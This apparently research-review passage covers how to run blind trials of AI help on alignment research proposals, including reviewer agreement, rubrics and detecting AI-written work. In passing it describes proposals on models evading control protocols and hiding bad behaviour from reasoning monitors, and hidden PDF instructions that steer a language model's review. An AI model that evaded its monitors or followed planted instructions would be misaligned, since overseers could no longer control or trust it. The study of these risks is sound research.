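Ratkovic, Gschwend and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing GPT for Enhanced Academic Writing*, randomly assigned 22 early-career social scientists to unrestricted use of GPT-4 or to no AI while they spent three days improving their own manuscripts in September 2024 (date from Wendering, Ratcovic and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from an AI Sprint*). Faculty and postdocs scored every manuscript on six criteria before and after the three days. AI raised the scores for clarity (+0.49, p = 0.009) and coherence (+0.43, p = 0.036) but had no detectable effect on originality, rigour, depth of analysis or use of the literature.

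With 22 people and six criteria, both gains fall just short of statistical significance after a standard correction for multiple tests, and the abstract doesn't describe the graders as blind. The pattern is still plausible, since a language model can quickly tidy a manuscript but can't easily repair its research design. Rewriting all the documents in one style before review, as the Stanford group did, would remove the gains that Ratkovic and colleagues measured. That makes sense if the aim is to compare ideas, but not if clearer writing is part of what AI is supposed to contribute.

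Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, ran a much larger trial with blind reviewers, on much shorter texts. They recruited 300 people with a computer science background, most of them students, and had each edit three abstracts of published papers. The analysis leaves out three participants whose responses were malformed. Half the participants started from the real abstracts and half from versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the papers. Within each half, some knew where their abstract had come from and some didn't. Three reviewers, who didn't know who had written the starting text, compared each edited abstract with the published one and decided by majority vote whether to accept it.

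| Starting text | Editors not told the source | Editors told the source |
|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 73.0% accepted | 73.6% accepted |
| GPT-4o abstract | 70.6% accepted | 77.3% accepted |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The largest, between editors who knew they were working on AI text and editors who didn't, has a p-value of 0.08. Editors who didn't know the source changed the AI abstracts less, by about 63 characters on average, and found them more readable. Those with doctorates, however, rewrote the AI text more heavily than the human text.

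An AI draft with light editing does about as well as an expert's draft with light editing. The trial can't show whether AI made anyone's abstract better, because every editor started from a draft. The editors were also summarising finished research, so the trial didn't test the choice of problem, method and interpretation, which makes up most of a safety proposal.

The largest experiment was on peer reviewers, whose reports are a kind of expert analytic writing. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked with the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions. Some reviewers had to work without AI, while others could use it to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. The organisers randomly selected a tenth of the papers whose authors accepted either policy, 1,686 papers, and switched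 them to the AI ban.

The policy made little difference. Papers scored an average of 3.31 out of 6 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser rule, and the conference accepted 27.0% and 26.5% of them. Reviews under the looser rule were about 7% longer, and area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rated these reviews 0.08 points better on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. In a second randomisation, which compared reviews of the same paper by people under the two rules, the quality difference was almost zero (−0.007).

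The area chairs rated longer reviews higher, and the 0.08 advantage halved when Kim and colleagues controlled for length. An earlier NeurIPS experiment, which they cite, found that evaluators gave reviews higher marks when someone had padded them without adding useful information. Length could mislead reviewers of research proposals in the same way, and the AI ideas in the Stanford study were longer than the human ones. Kim and colleagues also don't describe the area chairs as blind to the policy. They do cite an ICLR 2025 experiment in which reviewers randomly received automated feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who got feedback, 27% revised their reviews, and blinded evaluators found the revised reviews more informative.

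The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans before running an experiment, lists two further trials. *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, from Peking University, was due to test AI-assisted research writing in late 2025. The other plans to give economics PhD students and junior economists access to AI, follow them for 24 months, and count how often journals reject their papers without review and how often they ask for revisions. The journal editors judging the papers would not need to know about the experiment. This method would suit alignment research less well, because much of it never goes to a journal.

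### Keeping the unassisted group unassisted

All these designs need a group that really works without AI. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run experiments on what AI adds to human performance, mostly in areas such as biosecurity and software. One interviewee pointed out that the control group in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot.

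Some ICML reviewers used AI despite a ban and a severe penalty. In an anonymous survey after the review process had ended, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. The organisers had also hidden instructions in each PDF that made a language model insert two particular phrases into any review it helped to write, which caught about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. They rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the rule.

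Hidden use shrinks the difference that a trial measures. If AI helps everyone who uses it by about the same amount, then

measured difference = (share using AI in the assisted group − share using it in the unassisted group) × true effect of using AI

In the ICML survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the looser rule used AI, 69 points more than under the ban. With that gap, a trial would show about 69% of the true effect. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 65% of sampled reviews from the looser group as wholly or partly AI-written, and 52% of those from the group under the ban. With a gap of only 13 points, a true gain of half a point would show up as 0.06.

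The two figures measure different things. Pangram can't detect when somebody used AI to understand a paper, and it may flag text that AI only polished. The survey covers only people who chose to answer. But by either figure, the finding that AI policy made no difference is weaker evidence about AI than the size of the conference suggests.

Researchers can control AI use more tightly when participants work in one place. Hong and colleagues gave everyone locked-down laptops and blocked chatbots on both the laptops and the network, and only four of the 76 people in the group without AI reported using it. Hazra and colleagues disabled copying in their editor after people in pilot studies pasted the abstracts elsewhere to work on them. An alignment researcher writing a serious proposal needs papers, code and probably a model to experiment on, so a locked-down laptop would be a real handicap. Even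 the ICML ban had to exempt AI built into search engines and grammar checkers.

Paskov and colleagues list some milder measures, including an amnesty at the end of the study that lets participants admit to using AI without losing their pay. They also note that strong incentives give the unassisted group a reason to cheat. A prize like the $1,000 that the Stanford group offered for the best ideas would be such an incentive in a study that bans AI.

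People may also refuse to take part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August it started a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task time by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but the intervals for both estimates included zero.

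METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because so many developers avoided working without AI. Some wouldn't join, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The drop in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimate, since the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most.

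The same thing would probably happen with alignment researchers, few of whom still work without AI. Reviewers wouldn't see some of the damage. Several of METR's developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Unfinished proposals never reach the panel, so the unassisted group would contain only work that people found manageable without AI, and its average score would be too high. Hong and colleagues sensibly kept the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions in the main analysis and counted them as failures.

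METR is considering several changes, such as set tasks, shorter and more intensive sessions, and higher pay. Set tasks seem the most useful for research proposals, because participants couldn't hold back the topics where they would most miss AI. Randomising people instead of tasks would stop participants from choosing tasks to suit the condition, but METR expects it to put off even more of those who rely on AI. Asking researchers how much AI helps them is much cheaper but much less reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about earlier gaps between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

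The AI model that assisted participants use may change during a study. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed described a model that began refusing more requests while a study was being planned, after an update the researchers couldn't reverse. If an update reaches all the assisted participants at the same point in their work, the comparison is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing tool. If some participants finish before the update, they and the later participants have in effect received different treatments. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the model version, but that version may be out of date by publication. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it the following February, by which time newer models were out.

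Participants' skill with AI varies too. Paskov and colleagues suggest measuring it beforehand and balancing it between the groups, or training everyone. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups. Such training would do little for alignment researchers, who are more likely to need practice at working without AI.

Even when reviewers are blinded, participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations can affect how hard they work. Between the second and eighth weeks of the biology trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it had. A researcher who feels disadvantaged may give up early or put in extra hours to compensate, and reviewers would see only the proposal. Recording the time each person spends would at least show whether the two groups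 worked equally hard.

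## How safety researchers judge proposals: choosing reviewers and writing rubrics

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an alignment research trial in which half of a group of safety researchers are randomly assigned to use AI, the rest work without it, and experts score everyone's proposals blind. The closest evidence is about how often experienced safety researchers prefer the same proposal when reviewing, why they differ, and what helps them agree.

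In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experienced researchers' preferences among safety proposals to test whether AI models can pick out the ones the researchers prefer. An AI model wrote every proposal in the main study, so *TASTE* can't show whether AI help improves safety research. It does give an idea of whether a panel of safety researchers could detect any improvement.

### How the TASTE panel worked

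Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, the safety organisation Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals. The team wrote some more questions by hand and kept 45 in total. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering, mostly by AI, cut each set of 80 to three. That left 135 proposals of roughly 280 words each.

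One proposal is about control protocols, the safeguards that developers put around a model they don't trust. People who test these protocols usually know the written rules, but a model working inside one also has access to information such as response delays. The proposal is to measure whether this extra information helps the model get around the safeguards, by comparing attacks from a model given only the rules with attacks from one also given transcripts of its earlier sessions.

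The ten reviewers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. They came from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre. Four of them scored the three proposals on each question, rating the research question, the approach and the proposal overall from 1 to 5, and their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for every five questions, or about six minutes per proposal, whereas reviewers in the Stanford idea study took 32 minutes per idea.

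The four reviewers then split into two pairs. Each pair spent an hour per five questions discussing their disagreements, and then each reviewer revised their own scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between reviewers in different pairs, which is a good choice because two people who have just argued about a proposal may agree only because one of them is persuasive.

### How often the reviewers agreed

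The table shows how often a reviewer's preference between two proposals on the same question matched the preferences of reviewers in the other pair. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reviewer's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% to 68% after discussion, but the first figure covers all judgements and the second covers only those made with strong confidence. Among strong-confidence judgements alone, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, and across all judgements it fell slightly. The strong-confidence figures come from only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, so the nine-point rise could easily be due to chance. One researcher also supplied about half of the 65.

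There is still some reason to think that discussion helps. When Baig and colleagues averaged each confident reviewer's original score with their partner's, agreement was 57%, no better than before, so the gain from discussion probably didn't come from cancelling out random error. Confidence also meant very little before discussion. Perhaps reviewers who are still confident after hearing objections have better reason to be.

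A small calculation shows how much these percentages matter. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each reviewer independently picks it with probability p. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

At 53% agreement, a reviewer's chance of being right, p, is about 0.62, and at 68% it is 0.80. It would take a majority vote of eleven reviewers with p = 0.62 to be right as often as one with p = 0.80. Eleven is an optimistic estimate, since reviewers in one field tend to make the same mistakes. The data also can't rule out that agreement before discussion was really 50%, in which case adding reviewers wouldn't help.

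To build the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one reviewer was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They included each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The estimate depends somewhat on which pairs the cap removed, and other ways of applying the cap gave estimates from 70% to 82%. Three reviewers supplied 79 of the 92 preferences, and one of them supplied 38.

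The 77% figure therefore applies to easy cases. A trial of AI assistance couldn't select cases this way, because it has to score every proposal participants hand in. Dropping the pairs reviewers found hard to separate would remove the cases where AI made little difference and make its effect look larger than it is. Investigators could still collect confidence ratings and report the confident judgements separately.

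TASTE also covers little interpretability research, because Baig and colleagues told the model not to propose interpretability work that went beyond probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations). Reviewers' agreement on interpretability proposals could be higher or lower.

### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

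| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One reviewer misread the proposal | 17% |
| One reviewer didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both reviewers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
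| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing knowledge, which more time and a better document might fix. Six minutes per proposal is probably a major reason for the 17%.

The top two causes are harder to fix. For example, two reviewers discussed a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) leave detectable traces. One ranked it top because it seemed the simplest first step. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a rival proposal because of research showing that jailbroken models sometimes lie. Both kept their rankings after the discussion. It's not clear that either was wrong, and a third opinion would only show which view is more common.

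Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, which covers topics such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory, where no experiment can settle who is right. They rated critiques of short position texts, reasoning that people can agree on how good an objection is even if they disagree about the conclusion. Four to six raters scored each of 52 critiques independently, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. The typical gap between a rater's scores and the final average, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.08–0.13 before discussion to 0.06–0.07 afterwards. Some of that fall is automatic, because the final average includes the raters' own revised scores. Only three large disagreements remained. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong it was.

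The biggest obstacle was that raters interpreted the same critique differently, or disagreed about whether a point was so obvious that the person being criticised must already have considered it. For example, four raters gave overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70 to a critique that objected to compulsory ethnic mixing of neighbourhoods because people have a right to choose where they live. Cooper and colleagues think texts that explain more of their background would prevent some of this, which is an argument for making proposals longer than TASTE's 280 words.

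### Comparisons with human proposals

Baig and colleagues also describe two small comparisons with human work in an appendix. In one, researchers judged proposals from the AI pipeline against paraphrased human proposals, and against proposals that Opus 4.6 wrote without the pipeline. Each side won about half the time in both matchups. These results don't show that AI proposals are as good as human ones, because the reviewers agreed with each other only about half the time, and a panel like that would produce an even split whatever it was comparing. The comparison had no discussion stage or confidence ratings, and Baig and colleagues concluded that reviewers would have needed discussion and more time.

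*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) has a similar result. Experts compared a trained model's proposals with ones derived from published papers, and the model's proposals won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. The experts were unanimous on only 5% to 12% of the judgements. If three experts judged each pair, random choices between win, tie and loss would have been unanimous 11% of the time.

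The other comparison in the TASTE paper used a real selection meeting. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals on AI control with an earlier pipeline, chose the best two, and edited them to look like typical Fellows Program proposals. They submitted both to a meeting that was choosing projects for the next group of fellows. The people choosing weren't told that an AI had written the two proposals, and nobody noticed. The proposal about getting a model's written reasoning to reflect how it really reached its answer came last out of 74. The other, about whether a model can hide bad behaviour from a system that summarises its reasoning, came 37th.

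With only two proposals, this result shows at most that the best of 40 AI proposals can pass for an average human one. Baig and colleagues attribute this partly to good AI proposals and partly to hurried review, since reviewers had at most half an hour.

### Agreement and being right

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. In TASTE, the best AI model, Fable 5, matched the panel's preferences 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Current models are therefore poor substitutes for a panel, but this doesn't prove their judgement is worse. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points out that TASTE scores models against experts' preferences, not how the research turns out.

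In Jaffe and Sherburn's own test, a model or a human expert chooses the experiments, a separate AI agent runs them, and the score is the measured result. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the strongest expert on each task with less than half the computing time on average (a factor of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks were chosen for their quick, clear feedback, so this result doesn't carry over to work without such feedback. It does suggest that when a model and a panel disagree, the model isn't always the one that's wrong.

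Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI worry that if developers train or select AI systems for work that gets past reviewers, the mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. A panel could then agree, confidently and after discussion, that a flawed proposal is excellent. This matters most for comparisons of AI working alone, but it also applies to assisted work, where a person has at least had the chance to catch the mistake.

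### Anchors that invite a guess

The TASTE rubric ties each overall score to a kind of author. A 5 is the work of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher, a 3 is what a MATS scholar might pitch over lunch, and a 1 is a "typical LLM idea".

This did little harm in TASTE, where every proposal came from a model. The anchors spread the scores across the whole scale. Of 1,071 overall scores, 524 were 1 or 2, 397 were 3, and 150 were 4 or 5. The reviewers never scored MATS scholars' proposals on this scale, so we can't conclude that half of the AI proposals were as good as a scholar's.

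Using the same anchors to compare assisted and unassisted work would be a serious mistake, because a reviewer can't award a 1 or a 2 without considering whether the proposal looks like the work of a language model. The reviewer's guess about its origin then becomes part of the score. A reviewer who recognises a model's prose will tend to score the proposal low even if the idea is good. A researcher's own bad idea doesn't fit any point on the scale, and will probably get a 2. The anchors also shift as models improve. A "typical" idea from a model in 2026 may be better than one from 2024, so scores from different years won't be comparable.

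Baig and colleagues anticipated some of this. They told reviewers to concentrate on the concepts and not just pick out text that sounded like a language model. But that advice is hard to follow with a scale that mentions language models at its low end.

Cooper and colleagues based their scores on content instead. A critique's strength is how far it refutes the claims it attacks, and its centrality is how badly the position would suffer if those claims were false. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. For example, one position text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, including the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique wrongly objects that the other premise, which only reports one of her beliefs, already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. A second critique correctly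 points out that calling all her beliefs true is itself a moral claim if some of them are about what people ought to do. It got 0.95, 1 and 1. The raters could score both critiques without considering who wrote them.

The same can be done for proposals. The right-hand column below is one possible rewrite of the TASTE scale.

| Score | TASTE's anchor | An anchor based on content |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Idea from a full-time, experienced alignment researcher | The result would change how developers train, test or deploy a model, and the experiments could deliver it as described |
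| 4 | Research scholar on a good day | As for 5, but one part of the design needs rethinking first |
| 3 | Research scholar | The question is worth answering, but the experiments would leave an obvious rival explanation open |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, weak for a human | The experiments would work, but the result would add little to what the field knows |
| 1 | Typical language-model idea | The experiments couldn't answer the question, or a public paper has already answered it |

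Some of TASTE's other instructions are worth keeping. Baig and colleagues told reviewers to ignore easily fixed details, such as which model or dataset to use, and to mark two proposals as equal if they couldn't honestly say which was better. Reviewers also had to penalise an idea that a widely read public paper had already covered, but not one that resembled an unpublished project.

### Separate criteria

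The rewritten scale ranks an important question with a flawed experiment above a minor question with a good one, but a sensible reviewer could prefer the reverse. Such disagreement over weights made up 21% of the TASTE total, and rewording can't remove it from a single score. Reviewers can instead score importance, soundness, novelty and clarity separately, and the investigators should set the weights before they see any scores.

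| Criterion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | No decision about AI safety would depend on the result | The result would matter for one method or one type of model | The result would matter for how developers handle most advanced models |
| Soundness | The experiments can't separate the claim from its main rival | They could, with a control or baseline that the reviewer can name | They can, as described |
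| Novelty | The reviewer can name a public paper with the same question and method | A known method on a new problem, or the reverse | After a search, the reviewer finds no close match |
| Clarity | Two careful readers would describe different projects | The aim is clear, but parts of the method need guesswork | Another researcher could start work from the text |

A blind review in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate scores can reveal differences an overall score hides. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents in four areas of AI research, half of them AI proposals and half human papers from 2026. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 11 points lower overall, 4 points lower on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success (whether the idea would work). One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation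 and contribution but lower on feasibility and expected success. Its overall score was only 3 points below the human average.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the human papers reported completed work, which makes success easier to believe in. The reviewers also suspected that most of the AI proposals were AI-made. Still, the pattern matches the Stanford studies, where AI ideas read well but disappointed when people tried them.

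Another reason to score clarity separately is that it was one of the two qualities that AI improved in the trial by Ratkovic and colleagues, and an overall score would hide the source of such a gain. Clarity also seems to take the least expertise to judge. In a study of student proposals, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues found that AI judges came closest to the human reviewers on clarity and did less well on criteria such as novelty and feasibility.

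Reviewers may not be able to tell the parts of a split score apart. Cooper and colleagues found that raters often couldn't say whether a critique made a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a central one, so the researchers compared only the product of strength and centrality. Reviewers could confuse importance and novelty in the same way, since a new result on a familiar question can count as either. A pilot would show which criteria reviewers can separate.

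A pilot would also show whether the panel's members agree with each other. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated AI-written research plans on lung cancer. Their agreement on overall quality was worse than chance, and the gap between two experts' ratings of the same plan was larger than the gap between the two kinds of AI system being tested. The paper recommends more experts, rater training, example plans with agreed scores, a way to settle disputes, and separate scores for things like factual correctness and method.

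The pilot needs a demanding test of agreement. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a trial of AI-drafted feedback for university students, three experts practised on ten pairs before the blind comparison, and at least two of them agreed on nine of the ten. That is only slightly better than chance if the choices were the first item, the second or a tie, because at least two of three people answering at random would then agree on about 78% of pairs.

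### Choosing the reviewers

The TASTE reviewers were strongly confident in only 65 of their 353 post-discussion comparisons, partly because they were often judging proposals outside their own specialities. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies give researchers proposals in their narrower areas of expertise.

Some studies set a looser standard. Dong and colleagues required their 12 reviewers to have at least two publications in a relevant area, but the areas were as broad as machine learning or AI for science, and seven of the reviewers were PhD students. Someone can meet that standard without knowing how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner required each of their proposal writers to have a paper on at least one of the problems in the study, a stricter rule that would suit reviewers too.

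Specialists who have spent years on a method tend to think it matters, and they may share mistaken assumptions that an outsider would question. Separate criteria can help, because different reviewers can score different ones. Specialists could score soundness and novelty, which depend on knowing the literature and the usual ways experiments fail, while a broader group scores importance and clarity.

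In a narrow speciality, reviewers are more likely to know the writers. Alignment is a small field, and a few organisations recur in these studies as employers, funders, mentors and judges. Cooper and colleagues' raters had written some of the critiques in the dataset, and one of the position texts was a blog post by Oesterheld, who was also a rater. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the raters, but they admit that it was often obvious when a language model had written one, and that the long critiques they wrote themselves had a distinct style and were almost always strong.

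Excluding a participant's mentors, co-authors and colleagues from reviewing their work is an obvious rule, but in some subfields it might leave hardly anyone to review it. Recruiting reviewers from several organisations or from neighbouring academic fields helps a little. Setting the questions in advance and having participants write new proposals for the study also helps, because reviewers can't have already seen the proposals as preprints or forum posts. They may still recognise an idea that a participant has been talking about for a year.

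Reviewers may also recognise some authors, which could favour one group. A researcher who writes alone keeps their usual phrases and favourite citations, while one who drafts with a model may lose them. Reviewers would then recognise more of the unassisted writers, and any goodwill or grudge towards people they know would mainly affect that group's scores. Rewriting every proposal in one style would reduce this, though it wouldn't hide the citations or the choice of method. Investigators can at least ask reviewers, after they have scored a proposal, whether they think they know the author or have seen the idea before. They should ask this separately from the question about AI, and report results with and without the recognised proposals.

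Reviewers also differ in how much AI writing they read, which probably affects how easily they spot it, so investigators should record how much each reviewer reads and spread those who read a lot across the panel. Familiarity with AI writing also matters for judging the substance. Cooper and colleagues found that models sometimes make a correct point and then, in the next few sentences, show that they haven't understood it. A reader who isn't used to this may give full credit for the first sentence and skim the rest.

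TASTE's discussion stage would be risky to copy directly. If one reviewer suspects that a proposal is AI-written and says so, the partner is no longer blind either, and their two scores are not fully independent. Reviewers could instead discuss practice proposals before the trial starts, which would still bring out misreadings and different standards. If the investigators also want reviewers to discuss the real proposals, they should save the scores given beforehand, forbid talk about who or what wrote a proposal, and keep TASTE's arrangement of separate pairs, in which reviewers talk only with their partner.

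## Whether reviewers can tell which work used AI

Stopping reviewers from discussing who wrote a proposal won't help much if each of them can work it out alone. There doesn't appear to be a published test of how well alignment researchers can do this with alignment proposals. In the closest test, from physics, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers to score one-page project plans and guess whether a person or an AI wrote each one (*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*).

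### Thirty-two physics plans

For each of eight real research projects, Liu and colleagues had an expert write a title, some background and a goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic turned these into a plan without using AI. Another student, from a different speciality, gave the same text to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in the summer of 2025 and kept each model's first answer. The eight human plans and 24 AI plans all followed one template, with a sentence of background, a sentence on the goal, and up to five steps with a time estimate for each.

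Four faculty members or senior postdocs read all 32 plans. They correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Individual reviewers were right between 59% and 88% of the time. Claude's plans were a little harder to spot (72%) than DeepSeek's (81%) or ChatGPT's (84%).

Because three quarters of the plans came from AI, a reviewer who answered "AI" every time would have been right 75% of the time, well ahead of the weakest reviewer. A fairer summary is the average of the 79% and the 72%, which is about 75%, since always giving the same answer would score only 50% on that measure. In a trial with equal numbers of AI and human plans, reviewers with these rates would be right about three times in four when they suspected AI:

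0.79 / (0.79 + 0.28) = 0.74

Here 0.28 is the share of human plans that the reviewers wrongly attributed to AI.

The reviewers had help that they wouldn't get in most trials, because the four plans for a project shared a title and a reader could compare them to look for the odd one out. Nobody told the reviewers how many plans were human, but at least one kept count and guessed "AI" for a plan because they had already judged two others to be human.

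Reviewers guessed each plan's origin before they scored it, so the guess could affect the score. Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer do the scoring first and found that the order made no difference, but they didn't run this check on people. The four reviewers were also authors of the paper. They knew what the study was about and probably knew some of the planners, and one clue they mentioned was a reference to an experiment that suggested a particular institute.

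Only the human plans went through GPT-4o to correct typos and grammar. This removed an obvious giveaway, but it may also have added some AI phrasing to them, which might explain some of the cases where reviewers mistook a human plan for an AI one. It would have been better to put all 32 plans through the same rewrite.

The human reviewers gave the two groups almost identical average scores, 3.52 out of 5 for the human plans and 3.51 for the AI ones. Reviewers could often tell the plans apart but didn't favour either group overall, although a bias and a real difference in quality could have cancelled out. They preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, and the AI plans did best where the human plan was weak, such as one on gravitational waves that scored 2.4. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Much of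 this correlation is automatic, because they calculate the lead by subtracting the human plan's score.

AI models were much better at guessing which plans used AI. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each classified all 32 plans correctly, which is a big change from 2023. Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating science*, mixed 20 abstracts of studies that ChatGPT had invented into the real submissions to a conference on decision-making. Human reviewers and GPT-4 rated how likely each abstract was to be AI-generated on a scale from 0 to 10. The humans rated the invented abstracts about four points higher than the real ones, but GPT-4 rated the two almost the same.

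The AI reviewers in the physics study also scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human ones (4.47 against 3.59 for Opus 4.8, and 4.41 against 3.47 for ChatGPT). Recognising AI plans probably isn't the cause, since Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, failed to recognise a third of them and still scored the AI group half a point higher. The gap was widest on clarity and structure, where the AI plans got nearly full marks, so the models may favour that style of writing. There is no answer key, so the AI reviewers could be right and the human reviewers wrong. But both frontier models gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans, which the human reviewers liked least.

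### What gave the plans away

The reviewers wrote down the reasons for their guesses, some about a plan's surface style and others about its content. The table combines the cues that human and AI reviewers cited, which overlapped a good deal.

| | Surface style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed to AI | "Too clean"; impersonal prose; repeated parallel phrasing; tight, template-like structure | No citations; round or unrealistic timelines; irrelevant methods; long lists of tools; a stock step for managing risk |
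| Pointed to a person | First person ("we"); odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs" | Papers cited by author and year; specific numerical ranges; a narrow, feasible scope; insider references |

Some of these cues were poor. The template allowed up to five steps, so a five-step plan was no sign of AI. Reviewers were suspicious when a plan tacked on a step using a language model, but the expert's own brief for a project on laser machining had suggested using one. One reviewer took a mention of LiteBIRD, a planned satellite, as a sign of an insider, but one of ChatGPT's plans mentions it too. The human reviewers also applied the cues inconsistently, and sometimes one took a feature as a sign of human writing while another took it as a sign of AI.

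Liu and colleagues print all four plans for one project, which asks whether a certain kind of field could have driven inflation, the very rapid expansion of the early universe. The human plan describes the work as an internship and allows 12 to 16 weeks. The three AI plans allow 12, 15 and 20 months, and each ends with a step for writing up and publishing the results, which the human plan doesn't have. ChatGPT's plan names a journal and a conference.

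Rewriting every plan in one style would remove the surface cues but leave the 20 months and the conference, which are part of what the plan proposes. If the rewrite changed them, reviewers would be scoring something its author never suggested. Investigators could delete timelines and citations from every plan, but reviewers need these to judge whether a project is feasible and new.

Rewriting AI text sentence by sentence leaves the order of the argument unchanged, and a very orderly argument can be a clue that AI was used. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one reader blindly judged 120 introductions to research articles, half real and half AI-generated. The reader flagged 24 of the 30 that a model had written from a basic prompt, and all 30 that it had written when told to follow the standard scheme for introductions (set out the topic, show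 a gap, fill it). This was only one reader, but the result suggests that asking for textbook structure makes AI text easier to spot.

Content that suggests AI use can also be a good reason for a low score. A reviewer who finds a timeline unrealistic may mark the plan down and also guess that an AI wrote it, without the guess affecting the mark. Accurate guesses therefore don't prove that bias affected the scores, so it is harder to interpret a blinding index (a number that is 0 when guesses about origin are random and 1 when all are correct).

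Rewriting can also change how good a text seems. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from NLP papers. The new versions used longer words and a less varied vocabulary, and 20 experts who read a sample of the pairs found the new versions clearer and more exciting overall. If investigators rewrite only one group's work, as Liu and colleagues did lightly, reviewers may score that group higher and also gain new clues to which group it is.

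The experts in the Stanford study's small test couldn't spot the AI ideas after all the ideas went through the same rewrite, but stronger readers might have spotted them. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), which covers 72 models and 36,427 documents, reports that the best models now match trained detectors at telling whether AI wrote the prose, and can also tell whether the ideas came from a person or an AI. Having an AI rewrite a person's text only partly hid its human author.

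An earlier test with weaker tools suggests that repeated rewriting removes some of the signs that a model wrote the text. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) took research problems from published papers, had six models propose solutions, and trained classifiers to tell these from the human solutions. This became harder as the ideas were repeatedly paraphrased, presumably because the classifiers had relied partly on wording.

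Models that recognise AI work are a practical problem for blind review, because a curious reviewer could paste a proposal into a chatbot and get a better guess than their own. The models usually offer a guess and can quote passages to support it. Investigators should explicitly forbid reviewers from using chatbots this way.

### Why other studies found that people were guessing

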